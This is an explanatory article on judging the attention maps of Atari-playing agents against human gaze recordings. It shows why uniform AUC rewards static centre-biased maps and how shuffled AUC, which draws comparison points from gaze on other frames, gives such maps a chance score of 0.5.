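# Shuffled AUC and chance baselines for judging an agent's attention map

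## Attention maps, gaze recordings and three claims about an agent

An attention map is a grid of numbers showing how much each part of an image matters to a neural network. Researchers make these maps for agents that act from images, most often programs that play Atari games, hoping to learn what the agents base their choices on. They commonly score a map by comparing it with recordings of where people looked while playing the same game. But game screens have a fixed layout and people keep looking at the same places, so a map that never changes can score well. Shuffled AUC, a measure from research on predicting human gaze, takes its comparison points from gaze on other frames, so an unchanging map scores the same as a random guess. How much this helps depends on where the map came from and what the reader wants it to show.

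A policy is a rule that turns the current state into an action. A policy network is a neural network that implements such a rule, taking in an image or a few frames and outputting an action or a probability for each action. The agents that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained for *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* are typical. Each game frame, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, passes through four convolutional layers (banks of filters that respond to small local patterns) and then a recurrent layer that carries memory over from earlier frames. The network then produces one number, called a logit, for each available action. Logits can take any value, and a final step called the softmax turns them into probabilities. None of these steps shows which part of the screen mattered, so an attention map has to come from another source.

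### Two ways to get a map

One option is to build the map into the network. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, first turn the frame into a coarse grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds a key, which is a short vector to match against, and a value, which is the content to pass on. Both also carry a code for the cell's position. A recurrent network then issues a query vector *q*, computed from its own state at the previous time step, and the weight of cell (*i*, *j*) depends on how well the query matches the key there:

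$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i',j'})}$$

These weights, which sum to 1, are the attention map. The network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values of all cells, which gives a single vector. The agent issues four queries at each step, so it has four maps and four vectors. The part that picks the action receives the current frame only through these vectors, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Mott and colleagues checked this on four games by deleting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum, and the agent's performance did not get worse.

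That is a fairly strong guarantee, but it covers cells of the grid rather than patches of the screen, because the earlier layers have already mixed content from neighbouring places and previous frames into each cell. A query can also match on position alone, in which case it picks out the same cells whatever the screen shows.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, made a smaller change, inserting a small attention module between the convolutional and fully connected layers of a standard Atari network. The module gives each cell a weight, and the map shows those weights spread back over the pixels that feed each cell. In their main version, the weights need not sum to 1 and the cells stay separate afterwards. This weakens the guarantee, because the next layer has its own connection strengths for every cell and can amplify a cell with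 a low weight or discard one with a high weight.

The other option leaves the network alone and measures it from outside. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again and record how far the output moves. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, restate the score for a pixel (*i*, *j*) as

$$S_{\pi}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

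where *I* is the frame, Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) is the same frame with a soft-edged blur around that pixel, and π<sub>u</sub> stands for the logits. Blurring is gentler than covering the patch with a grey square, which would add an edge and a colour that the game never showed. To save computation Greydanus and colleagues score only every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80-by-80 frame comes to 256 blurred copies. Guo and colleagues then divide the map by its total so that it sums to 1.

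As an invented example, suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9. The differences are 1.0, 0 and −0.8, so the score is ½(1 + 0.64) = 0.82. The probability of moving left falls from about 73% to 40%, but left is still the most probable action. Suppose blurring another patch raises all three logits by exactly 1. Its score is 1.5, nearly twice as high, although the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps came out sharper. Mott and colleagues, who ran the same analysis on their own agent, compared probabilities instead. With that method, a patch scores zero if blurring it leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can still score high when the most probable action stays the same.

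Such a map has two further limits. Dividing by the total hides whether anything on the frame mattered much. And, as Mott and colleagues point out, blurring an empty part of the screen changes nothing, so the method gives no weight to places where the agent relies on something being absent. The method is still used despite these limits. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blurs patches of a robot's camera images and records how much worse the robot's action predictions become, because a policy's internal attention may not reflect what its actions depend on.

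### Atari-HEAD and the choice of human gaze as reference

For some years, people judged maps of either kind by eye. Guo and colleagues complained that no one could analyse the maps quantitatively without a standard of comparison. They adopted human gaze as the standard, using recordings from a dataset that Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) describe in *Atari-HEAD*.

Four amateur players who were familiar with the games played 20 Atari titles for a total of 117 hours. The dataset holds about 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples, or about 41 samples per action. An EyeLink 1000 eye tracker recorded gaze 1,000 times a second. Its average error, measured at the end of each trial, was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or just over half a centimetre on a screen 65 centimetres wide. This accuracy is necessary because many important objects in these games are tiny.

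Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, but here the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding the key down ran it at 20 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues chose this semi-frame-by-frame play partly because people take roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed a recorded action is a response to an earlier frame. In their Breakout example, the player's move to the left arrives 17 frames late, after the ball is lost. Slower play is also less tiring, so players blink less, and it gives them time to look at everything relevant. Choosing an action on one simple frame of Frostbite took a single fixation (a place where the eye rests) and 217 milliseconds, while a crowded frame took a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

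So the recordings show careful play by a few people under conditions closer to an agent's than to an arcade player's. The 329 million observations are also far from independent, because one fixation can span several frames at 20 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues warn that gaze on adjacent frames is highly correlated.

The case for gaze as a reference rests on older work about people. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* recounts a classic experiment in which Alfred Yarbus asked viewers different questions about a picture and found that their eye movements differed drastically with the question. Later studies of tasks such as making tea or a sandwich found that people's fixations were tightly coupled to what the task required. Atari-HEAD adds evidence from Atari games, where Zhang and colleagues gave a network that imitates human players a predicted gaze map along with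 the frame. The network matched the players' actions 7% better on average, and its game scores improved on 19 of the 20 games.

This is good evidence that gaze carries information about what the *person* will do. An agent trained from scratch on the score may have found a different way to play, so using gaze to judge it requires an extra assumption. Nikulin and colleagues made this assumption within the year, when they treated the recordings as ground truth for their built-in maps, and Guo and colleagues did the same for perturbation maps soon after. An agent also reaches frames that no person in the dataset ever saw, often because it plays worse. For those frames, Guo and colleagues had to train a second network to predict where a person would have looked, so the "human" side of the comparison is also a model's output. Newer work on robots still uses gaze. *GazeAct* (2026) offers human gaze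 recordings as a training target for a manipulation policy's attention, and *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents a rise in overlap with gaze, from 19% to 51%, as evidence that its training method works.

### What gaze leaves out

Only the fovea, the small central part of the retina, gives sharp detail. Overt attention moves the fovea onto something, and an observer can see the eyes move. Covert attention favours one object over others without any eye movement, as *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* explains, and its target may lie well away from the point of gaze. Benedetto and Poletti (2022), in *All eyes on attention*, give the example of a footballer who watches the ball while keeping track of an opponent in the corner of the eye. An eye tracker records overt attention directly.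 Researchers can measure covert attention only indirectly, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*.

Gaze recordings can also miss what a player is using from memory, because a player who checked something two seconds ago has no need to look again. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained a network to keep only enough of the screen to predict a human player's next action. In the racing game Enduro, predicted gaze falls on the distant road, but the network also keeps the player's own car. The player may be following the car in peripheral vision or from memory. Krauss and Yairi note that the car might instead help predict the action without the player attending to it, and their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

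Guo and colleagues conclude that gaze on a feature is a sufficient but not a necessary sign that the feature matters. "Sufficient" seems too strong, since people also look at things to dismiss them. But it is hard to dispute that a feature can matter without drawing gaze, so an agent has not necessarily made a mistake when its map marks places where nobody looked.

### Three claims on one frame of Seaquest

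Saying that a map "tracks the agent's decisions" can mean any of three things. It may mean that the map resembles where people looked, which is gaze agreement. It may mean that the map changes with the current state, unlike a static map, which is the same for every frame. Or it may mean that altering the information in the marked regions would change the agent's action, which is decision dependence.

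A Seaquest frame in Guo and colleagues' paper is enough to distinguish these claims. In the game, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies that come in from the sides, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. A bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much oxygen is left. In this frame, human attention is on an enemy approaching from the left. The attention maps of agents trained to give distant rewards nearly full weight mark the oxygen bar.

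One map might mark the same patch to the left of the submarine on every frame. If the enemy happens to be there, the map agrees with gaze, but it is static, and if the agent is acting on the oxygen bar, blurring the patch won't change the action. A second map might follow a harmless fish across the far right of the screen. This map changes with every frame, but no one is looking at the fish, and the later layers of the network may discard the information about it. A third map might always mark only the oxygen bar. No one is looking at the bar and the map never changes, but if the agent surfaces when the bar runs low, its action depends on exactly the region marked. A static map can be accurate in this case because the bar stays in place while its contents change.

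Cases like the invented maps occur in practice. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's preferred move to the top of each frame, and trained agents to copy the expert. The agents' blur maps highlighted the hints, which sat in a fixed spot of no interest to an ordinary player. An agent can also play badly when its map agrees with human gaze. Guo and colleagues show a frame of Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent's map and the human map both mark Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, yet the agent runs into the ghost. Outside games, *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about images after training on human gaze. When the experimenters shuffled the gaze traces between examples, agreement with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, while accuracy barely changed, from 55.9% to 55.8%.

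The kind of map determines which claim is in doubt. A perturbation map shows a form of decision dependence by construction, at least for the logits and for blurring, so comparing it with gaze tests whether the agent relies on what people look at. With a built-in map, dependence is still a hypothesis, and resemblance to gaze cannot confirm or refute it. Mott and colleagues wanted to show that what their agent attends to influences its actions and does not merely correlate with them. Instead of using gaze, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest screen, and the agent shot at it.

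## How a map that ignores the frame can score well above 0.5

Measuring gaze agreement requires a rule that turns a map and a set of fixations into a number. Researchers who predict human gaze developed several such rules long before anyone applied them to game-playing agents. They call their programs saliency models and the resulting maps saliency maps. Their most widely used measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, according to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016).

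To compute AUC, experimenters usually start by setting a threshold on the map's values. Every place where the map exceeds the threshold counts as a predicted fixation. They then measure the share of real fixations that lie above the threshold and the share of a set of comparison points that do. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of the first share against the second, and AUC is the area under that curve.

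An equivalent definition is easier to reason with. Draw one fixated place *x* and one comparison point *y* at random. AUC is the probability that the map *M* gives the fixated place the higher value, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(M(x) > M(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(M(x) = M(y)\big)$$

A map that ranks every fixated place above every comparison point scores 1. A blank map, with the same value everywhere, produces only ties and scores 0.5, and a map of random noise scores 0.5 on average. Only the order of the values counts, so stretching or squashing the map's brightness scale doesn't change the score. Faint values in the wrong places also barely lower the score, as long as the fixated places rank higher.

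The definition doesn't specify where the comparison points come from. AUC-Judd uses every pixel without a fixation, while AUC-Borji uses a random sample of pixels spread evenly over the image. Bylinskii and colleagues note that the second approximates the first. Here, "uniform AUC" refers to both.

### A static map that scores 0.70

Suppose a map has only two values, so that each place is either marked or unmarked. Let *h* be the share of fixated places that it marks and *f* the share of comparison points that it marks. The fixated place wins when it is marked and the comparison point is not, which has probability *h*(1 − *f*). The two tie when both are marked or both are unmarked, which has probability *hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*). Adding the wins to half the ties gives

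$$\mathrm{AUC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

When comparison points are drawn uniformly from the screen, *f* is the fraction of the screen that the map marks. The map therefore scores above 0.5 whenever the marked region's share of gaze is larger than its share of the screen's area.

In a game where the central fifth of the screen receives 60% of gaze on every frame, a static map that marks only that fifth has *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, so its uniform AUC is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70. The map value at the fixated location is higher than at the random one in 48% of draws, equal in 44% and lower in 8%. If each frame has a single fixation, the score varies from frame to frame even though the map is static. It is 0.9 when the player looks at the central fifth and 0.4 otherwise, which again averages 0.70.

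A static map with more levels scores higher. Suppose the two-fifths of the screen surrounding the central fifth draw another 30% of gaze and the outermost two-fifths draw the last 10%. A map with three levels, highest in the middle, then scores 0.74. The best possible static map ranks places by how much gaze they draw on average, and its score depends only on how concentrated the average gaze is. If the central fifth drew 90% of gaze, even the two-valued map would score 0.85.

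### What uninformative maps score on other measures

Three other measures turn up regularly beside AUC, and a fixed gaze pattern affects each of them in a different way.

Normalised Scanpath Saliency (NSS) rescales the map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the fixated places. A score of 1 means that the map's values at those places are, on average, one standard deviation above its mean. Chance is usually given as 0. For a two-valued map, NSS is (*h* − *f*)/√(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the static map in the example scores 0.4/0.4 = 1.0.

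Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) compares the map, pixel by pixel, with a smoothed map of the fixations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for a map unrelated to gaze.

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) treats both maps as probability distributions that sum to 1. With *Q* for gaze and *P* for the map being scored, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

A lower KL is better, and 0 is perfect. KL has no fixed chance level, because a blank map's score depends on how concentrated the gaze is. KL also becomes enormous if the map is zero anywhere people looked, as the static map in the example is on the region that draws 40% of gaze. A static map that instead put 60% of its weight on the central fifth and 40% on the rest would have the same AUC, but its KL against gaze pooled over all frames would be 0 if gaze is even within each region.

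Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple maps on 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds:

| Map | AUC | NSS | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank (same value everywhere) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 |
| Blob at the centre of the image | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gaze on a different, randomly chosen image | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| One viewer's gaze on the same image | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 6.19 |
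| Estimated limit with unlimited viewers | 0.92 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first three maps contain no information about the image they are scored on, but their AUCs range from 0.50 to 0.78. The centre blob scores highest of the three, two-thirds of the way from 0.5 to the estimated ceiling of 0.92. Its AUC is almost as high as that of one person's fixations on the same image, although NSS separates the two more clearly. Gaze from another image does worse than the blob, presumably because a few dozen people looking at one picture give an uneven sample of the general pattern. On KL, that map and the single viewer's map score far worse than a blank one, because both have zeros where other people looked.

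A chance level of 0.5 is right for a blank or random map but too low for one that always marks the same sensible place.

### Why people look at the middle

Centre bias is the tendency to look near the middle of an image, whatever the image shows. A standard reference is Tatler's *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007), whose subtitle describes people choosing a viewing position "independently of motor biases and image feature distributions". So although photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle often draws viewers' gaze there, it cannot fully explain the bias. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (Mairon and Ben-Shahar, 2025) reviews evidence that the bias remains when the visual features lie towards the edges.

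The laboratory set-up adds several possible causes of the bias towards the centre. A typical experiment shows the picture in the middle of the screen, seats the viewer directly in front of it, and starts each trial with a marker at the same central point. A preference for the middle of the picture, the middle of the screen, the direction straight ahead or the starting point would therefore produce the same data. Mairon and Ben-Shahar describe how Bindemann tried to separate the first two by shifting the picture about 3.7 degrees to the left or right. The first eye movement went towards the shifted picture but stopped short of its centre, which suggests that the centres of the picture and the screen both matter.

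Mairon and Ben-Shahar showed 360 photographs to 20 students on a large display. The starting marker appeared in any of nine positions, with the photograph's centre 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees to one side of it. Each photograph was 13.7 degrees wide, so at the largest distance the eye started well outside the photograph. The first few fixations still clustered around the middle of the photograph wherever it appeared, although the distance from the marker affected the strength of the bias. This is good evidence that the photograph's centre attracts the eye. Mairon and Ben-Shahar did not try to rank that effect against the others.

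The central bias also depends on timing. In *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016), Rothkegel and colleagues controlled where viewers started looking and made them wait before their first eye movement. The wait significantly reduced the central bias of early fixations. Their model comparisons suggest that the sudden appearance of an image triggers a default response towards the centre, which then fades.

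That part of the bias should matter less in a game, where frames follow one another without a blank screen between them. The habit of looking near the center may carry over, since people also keep their gaze fairly central when they can move their heads freely or walk around. But games themselves give stronger reasons to expect a fixed gaze pattern.

### Fixed places on a game screen

Game designers mostly keep things in fixed places on the screen. The score and remaining lives have a permanent strip. In Breakout, the player's paddle moves along a single row near the bottom. In a driving game seen from behind the car, the road narrows towards a vanishing point that stays at roughly the same height. Players need information from these places repeatedly, so they keep looking back at them. *Strategic Gaze* (2026) lists both the spatial organisation of gameplay information and the visual properties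 of objects among the things that shape where players look.

The important part of the screen is often the centre. *Cloud Gaming With Foveated Graphics* (2018) reports 15 minutes of recorded gaze for each of four games, and gaze was densest there in all four. It was most concentrated in the first-person shooter AssaultCube, more spread out in the side-view platform game Trine 2, and most spread out in the racing game Little Racers, where some of it fell at the bottom left.

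In *Computational Modeling of Top-down Visual Attention in Interactive Environments*, Borji, Sihite and Itti tested a fixed map on a driving game and a flight combat game. They made the map by averaging the eye positions of other players and used it unchanged on every frame. It scored an NSS of 2.03 on the driving game and 2.3 on the flight combat game. The best of the saliency models they tested, which compute a new map for every frame from features such as colour and motion, scored 1.01 and 0.99. Borji and colleagues attribute the result partly to layout, since designers tend to put the main character, the road and the commands at the centre.

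In games with a fixed layout, though, the gaze pattern is not always centred. *Digging Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction* (Tavakoli, Rahtu and colleagues, 2019) compared a central blob with the average gaze map in the same driving game and in Hot Dog Bush, a two-dimensional game in which the player assembles hot dogs from ingredients at different stations.

| Map | Driving game, AUC | Driving game, NSS | Hot Dog Bush, AUC | Hot Dog Bush, NSS |
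|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.814 | 1.705 | 0.700 | 0.731 |
| Average gaze map | 0.796 | 1.588 | 0.740 | 2.052 |
| Combined saliency models | 0.768 | 1.112 | 0.675 | 0.902 |

On the driving game the blob is the best of the three. On Hot Dog Bush the average gaze map has nearly three times the blob's NSS, because the stations attract gaze and are not all in the middle. The saliency models also score higher than the blob on Hot Dog Bush, so a comparison with the blob alone might have suggested that they were responding to the current frame, but the average gaze map easily outscores them. Most Atari games resemble Hot Dog Bush more than a driving simulator in this respect, so a centre baseline alone is a weak control for them.

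The same problem affected a published method for predicting gaze in first-person cooking videos. Its AUC was 0.867, while Tavakoli and colleagues' average gaze map, which is the same for every frame in a dataset, scored between 0.885 and 0.893 on the three recipes. Gaze in these videos falls towards the lower part of the picture, where the hands and the table are.

### Fixed patterns inside the network

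A fixed pattern in gaze raises a map's score only if the map has a similar pattern. An agent's map can acquire one without anyone intending it, and the method used to make the map can add to it.

Many convolutional layers pad the image with a border of zeros so that their filters can be applied at the edges. A filter overlaps some of these zeros at the edge but none in the middle, so the same object can produce a different response depending on where it is. Later layers can use this difference to determine position. Mott and colleagues' agent does not need it, because its queries can match on position directly.

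Without padding, a pixel in the corner may feed only one cell of the final grid, while a pixel in the middle feeds many. If a method spreads each cell's weight back over the pixels that feed it and adds up the results, equal weights in every cell produce a map that is brightest in the middle. Blur maps have a similar bias against the border, because a blur centred on a corner pixel has about three-quarters of its area outside the frame and so disturbs less of the picture.

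Attention weights that must sum to 1 are another possible source. When nothing in the input is relevant to a query, the weight still has to go somewhere, and a network can learn to put it in a place where it does no harm. Language model researchers call such a place an attention sink, and the first token often serves as one regardless of its content. An image-based agent could learn to use a patch of empty background in the same way.

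The size of each of these effects has to be measured in each agent. They can also lower a score. If a sink sits in a corner region that covers a fifth of the screen but draws only 2% of gaze, a map that marks only that region has a uniform AUC of 0.41.

### Saliency models against their own centre biases

Hayes and Henderson, in *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, measured how much of saliency models' success came from the part of their maps that stays the same across images. They chose three well-known models that highlight places that stand out from their surroundings in features such as colour, brightness and edge orientation. They ran each model on 459 photographs and averaged its maps to isolate its fixed pattern. That average, which contains no information about any new photograph, served as that model's baseline.

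The gaze data came from three tasks. In one, 65 people tried to memorise 40 scenes. In another, 50 people rated how much they liked each of 50 scenes. In the last, 38 people searched for small letters hidden at random positions, and the analysis used only the 40 scenes without letters. Each scene appeared for 12 seconds. Hayes and Henderson dropped the first fixation of every trial because a central cross had determined its position. They computed R², the squared correlation between a map and the density of fixations, which gives the share of variation in gaze that the map accounts for.

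The differences below are in percentage points of R². A negative number means that the full model did worse than its own average map.

| Model | Memorising | Rating | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based visual saliency | −8.1 | −13.3 | +4.8 |
| Itti and Koch, with blur | −25.5 | −25.8 | +6.8 |
| Attention by information maximization | −33.2 | −32.5 | +5.3 |

In the two tasks where viewers showed a clear centre bias, the models scored 23 points lower on average when they took the picture into account. In the search task, the randomly placed letters drew people's gaze away from the middle, so the average maps predicted gaze much less well and the full models scored slightly higher.

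Adding information about the picture can make a prediction worse. Suppose a model's fixed part correlates with gaze at 0.7, for an R² of 0.49. Now add a picture-specific part that varies just as much, is unrelated to the fixed part, and correlates with gaze at 0.2. The correlation of the sum is (0.7 + 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.64, and R² falls to about 0.40. The new part contains information about gaze, but it also adds too much noise to improve the prediction. So Hayes and Henderson's result does not prove that the picture-specific part of these models is worthless, but it does show that the models' overall scores gave no good evidence for their underlying theory that such features guide the eye.

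A map can also outperform the centre bias alone. Hayes and Henderson had people rate small, isolated patches of each scene for how informative or recognisable they were, combined the ratings into "meaning maps", and multiplied these by each model's centre bias. The result explained about 10 points more than the centre bias alone in all three tasks.

The finding also does not carry over to newer saliency models, which build on large pretrained networks. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge compare their models with a baseline built, for each image, from the fixations on all the other images in the dataset. They measure the advantage in bits per fixation. One extra bit means that the probability the model assigns to the places people looked at is, as a geometric mean, twice the baseline's. Their model trained on all five of their datasets scores well above the baseline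 on each one.

Its results also show how poorly AUC measures that advantage. On the CAT2000 dataset, the model has an AUC of 0.891 and gains 0.52 bits over the baseline. On the DAEMONS dataset, its AUC is lower, at 0.848, but it gains 1.26 bits. Someone who saw only the AUC figures would think the model had learned more about the images in CAT2000 than about those in DAEMONS.

### GPT-4o heatmaps and a chance baseline of 0.5

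Some researchers still compare a uniform AUC with 0.5. For example, *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, June 2026) compared human gaze with heatmaps from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at 33 photographs of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. GPT-4o received the same photographs and returned 20 to 25 weighted points for each, which Wang and Vallejo turned into a smooth map.

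The maps had a mean AUC-Judd of 0.806, which Wang and Vallejo say "substantially exceeds the chance baseline of 0.5". Mean NSS was 0.99, CC was 0.52 and KL was 1.77. Three other models given the same instructions had AUCs between 0.779 and 0.840. Wang and Vallejo report no centre baseline, average gaze map or shuffled score.

The model produced these maps when asked to predict where people will look. They are not attention maps in the sense used for agents, which come from a network's internal weights or from altering its input. The model was also told to give high weight to faces, vehicles and hazards and to apply a "mild centre bias", so part of the fixed pattern was requested.

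GPT-4o's AUC means that its map ranks a randomly drawn pixel that counts as looked at above one that does not about four times in five. A blank or random map would not do that. But a blob in the middle reached an AUC of 0.78 and an NSS of 0.92 on Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, and the static map in the worked example reaches an NSS of 1.0, so GPT-4o's margin over a map that ignores the image could be small.

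It could also be larger than it appears from those numbers, because the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The photographs differ, and people have more time to look away from the centre in ten seconds than in two. Wang and Vallejo also define "fixated" differently, counting every pixel where the smoothed, averaged gaze map exceeds 0.1, so a pixel at the faint edge of a cluster counts as much as one at its peak. On the other hand, their viewers expected to be asked which pictures they liked most and least. That resembles Hayes and Henderson's rating task, in which the centre bias stayed strong over 12 seconds.

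KL is even harder to interpret here because the paper does not give the score of a blank map. On Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, a blank map scored 2.09. If a blank map scored about the same on these 33 images, the maps from Gemini Pro (2.75) and Claude (2.35) would be worse than blank ones by this measure. The models' AUC ranking is also uncertain, because a model could move up by following the instruction about centre bias more closely, without reading the scenes any better.

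GPT-4o's maps probably contain something specific to each photograph, since the model can recognise people and cars, and people look at both. The score of 0.806 cannot show how much this adds to a fixed central pattern, and it does not support Wang and Vallejo's suggestion that the model shares a human tendency to notice threats first. They could measure this contribution without recording any more gaze by scoring each photograph's gaze against a central blob, against the average gaze on the other 32 photographs, and against GPT-4o's map for a different photograph.

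## How shuffled AUC works and where it came from

Uniform AUC rewards a blob in the middle of the screen because the comparison points often land where hardly anyone looks. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison points from places where people looked on other frames. If players glance at the score throughout a game, the score strip appears about as often among the comparison points as among the fixated places, so a map gains nothing by always marking it.

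To compute the measure for an agent:

1. Take one frame, the agent's map for that frame, and the fixations that the eye tracker recorded on it.
2. Collect fixations from other frames of the same game as comparison points, keeping only their screen coordinates.
3. Read off this frame's map at every fixated place and every comparison point.
4. Compute AUC from those values.
5. Do the same for every frame and average the results.

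A fixation in the top left corner of frame 900 can therefore be used as a comparison point at the same position in frame 12, whatever frame 12 shows there.

Suppose there are *T* frames. Let *A<sub>ts</sub>* be the AUC of frame *t*'s map when the fixated places come from frame *t* and the comparison points from frame *s*. If every frame has equal weight, both when it is scored and when it supplies comparison points, then

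$$\mathrm{sAUC} = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{s\neq t} A_{ts}$$

The score splits by frame this way because AUC is an average over pairs of places. *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* (Wilming, Betz and colleagues, 2011) proves this for the fixated places, and the same reasoning covers the comparison points.

### Why a static map averages exactly 0.5

Take a static map and any two frames, *s* and *t*. *A<sub>ts</sub>* comes from pairing each fixation on *t* with each fixation on *s* and counting how often the one on *t* has the higher value. *A<sub>st</sub>* comes from exactly the same pairs, read from the same map, with the roles exchanged. Every win in the first count is a loss in the second, and every tie counts half in both. So

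$$A_{ts} + A_{st} = 1$$

Each of the *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs of frames adds 1 to the double sum, so dividing by *T*(*T* − 1) gives exactly ½.

This argument holds wherever people look and whatever the map marks. A blob in the centre, a blob in a corner and the average of all recorded gaze each score 0.5, as does a static map tuned on the same fixations used to score it.

The result holds only on average across frames. In the earlier example, a static map marks the central fifth of the screen, which draws 60% of gaze. With one fixation per frame, the map's shuffled AUC is 0.7 when the player looks at the central fifth and 0.2 otherwise, so the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

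If the map changes between frames, the pairs no longer have to cancel, because *A<sub>ts</sub>* uses frame *t*'s map and *A<sub>st</sub>* uses frame *s*'s. So an average above 0.5, with all frames weighted equally, means that the map changed and its changes were correlated with where people looked.

### Unequal weights and borrowed gaze

The cancellation fails when a pair of frames is weighted more heavily in one direction than in the other. Pooling all fixations can easily cause this, because frames with more fixations then supply more comparison points. In Atari-HEAD, for instance, a crowded frame can have several fixations, while a simple frame may have only one.

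Suppose half the frames are simple and have one fixation each, which lands in the central fifth of the frame 80% of the time. The other half are crowded and have five fixations each, 40% of which land there. Averaged over frames, the central fifth receives 60% of fixations. But five-sixths of the pooled comparison points come from crowded frames, so only 47% of them are central. A static map that marks the central fifth then scores 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.47)/2 ≈ 0.57, although it contains no information about any individual frame. Drawing the same number of comparison points from every frame removes this error, and weighting each frame's score by its number of fixations almost removes it.

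Taking the comparison points from another game can cause a larger error, because the second game's frames are never scored against the first. The same static map scores 0.65 if 30% of gaze in the other game falls in the central fifth, and 0.40 if 80% does. Comparison points from other players or levels can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

Other departures from the full calculation are mostly harmless. Sampling the comparison points at random adds noise but no systematic error. Experimenters can also leave out frames close in time, where gaze has hardly moved, as long as they leave out both earlier and later ones.

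### A map that follows an object

We can compare the static map with one that follows a single moving object. On a typical frame, this second map marks a small region that covers 5% of the screen and contains 50% of that frame's fixations and 10% of the fixations from other frames. The formula for two-valued maps, ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2, gives both its ordinary AUC and its shuffled AUC. Only *f*, the share of comparison points that the map marks, differs between the two.

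| Map | Fixations marked | Uniform points marked | Other frames' fixations marked | Uniform AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, central fifth | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Follows an object | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.725 | 0.70 |

The two maps score almost the same on uniform AUC, and a slightly better static map, such as the three-level one described earlier, would beat the object-following map. On shuffled AUC, the object-following map leads by 0.20. Its own score is a little lower than on uniform AUC because the object is usually in parts of the screen where people often look anyway.

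Real photographs show the same separation. On the photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues used, one viewer's gaze and a central blob had nearly equal uniform AUCs, but their shuffled AUCs were 0.64 and 0.51. Gaze from a different image had a shuffled AUC of 0.50, and the estimated ceiling with unlimited viewers was 0.81. The blob's extra 0.01 above 0.50 could come from unequal weights or from sampling.

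### The best map is a ratio of densities

A map that reproduced the current frame's gaze perfectly would still not get the highest possible shuffled AUC. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2018), Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge work out which map would by treating AUC as a guessing game. You see two places, *a* and *b*, and have to say which is a fixation on this image and which is a comparison point.

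Let *p*(*x*) be the density of gaze at place *x* on this image, and let *q*(*x*) be the density of the comparison points. If *a* is the fixation, the probability of seeing this pair is proportional to *p*(*a*)*q*(*b*). If *b* is the fixation, it is proportional to *q*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The best guess is *a* whenever the first product is larger, which is the same as

$$\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} > \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

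So the best map ranks places by *p*/*q*. For uniform AUC, *q* is the same everywhere, so the best map is the gaze density. For shuffled AUC, *q* is the average gaze density over other images, so the best map shows how much people look at each place relative to how much they usually look there.

Suppose a spot near the middle of the screen gets 6% of gaze on this frame and 6% on average, while a spot of the same size near the edge gets 2% on this frame and 0.5% on average. The middle spot gets three times as much gaze on this frame, so a map built for uniform AUC should rank it higher. A map built for shuffled AUC should rank the edge spot higher, because the ratio of its gaze on this frame to its average gaze is 4, compared with 1 for the middle spot.

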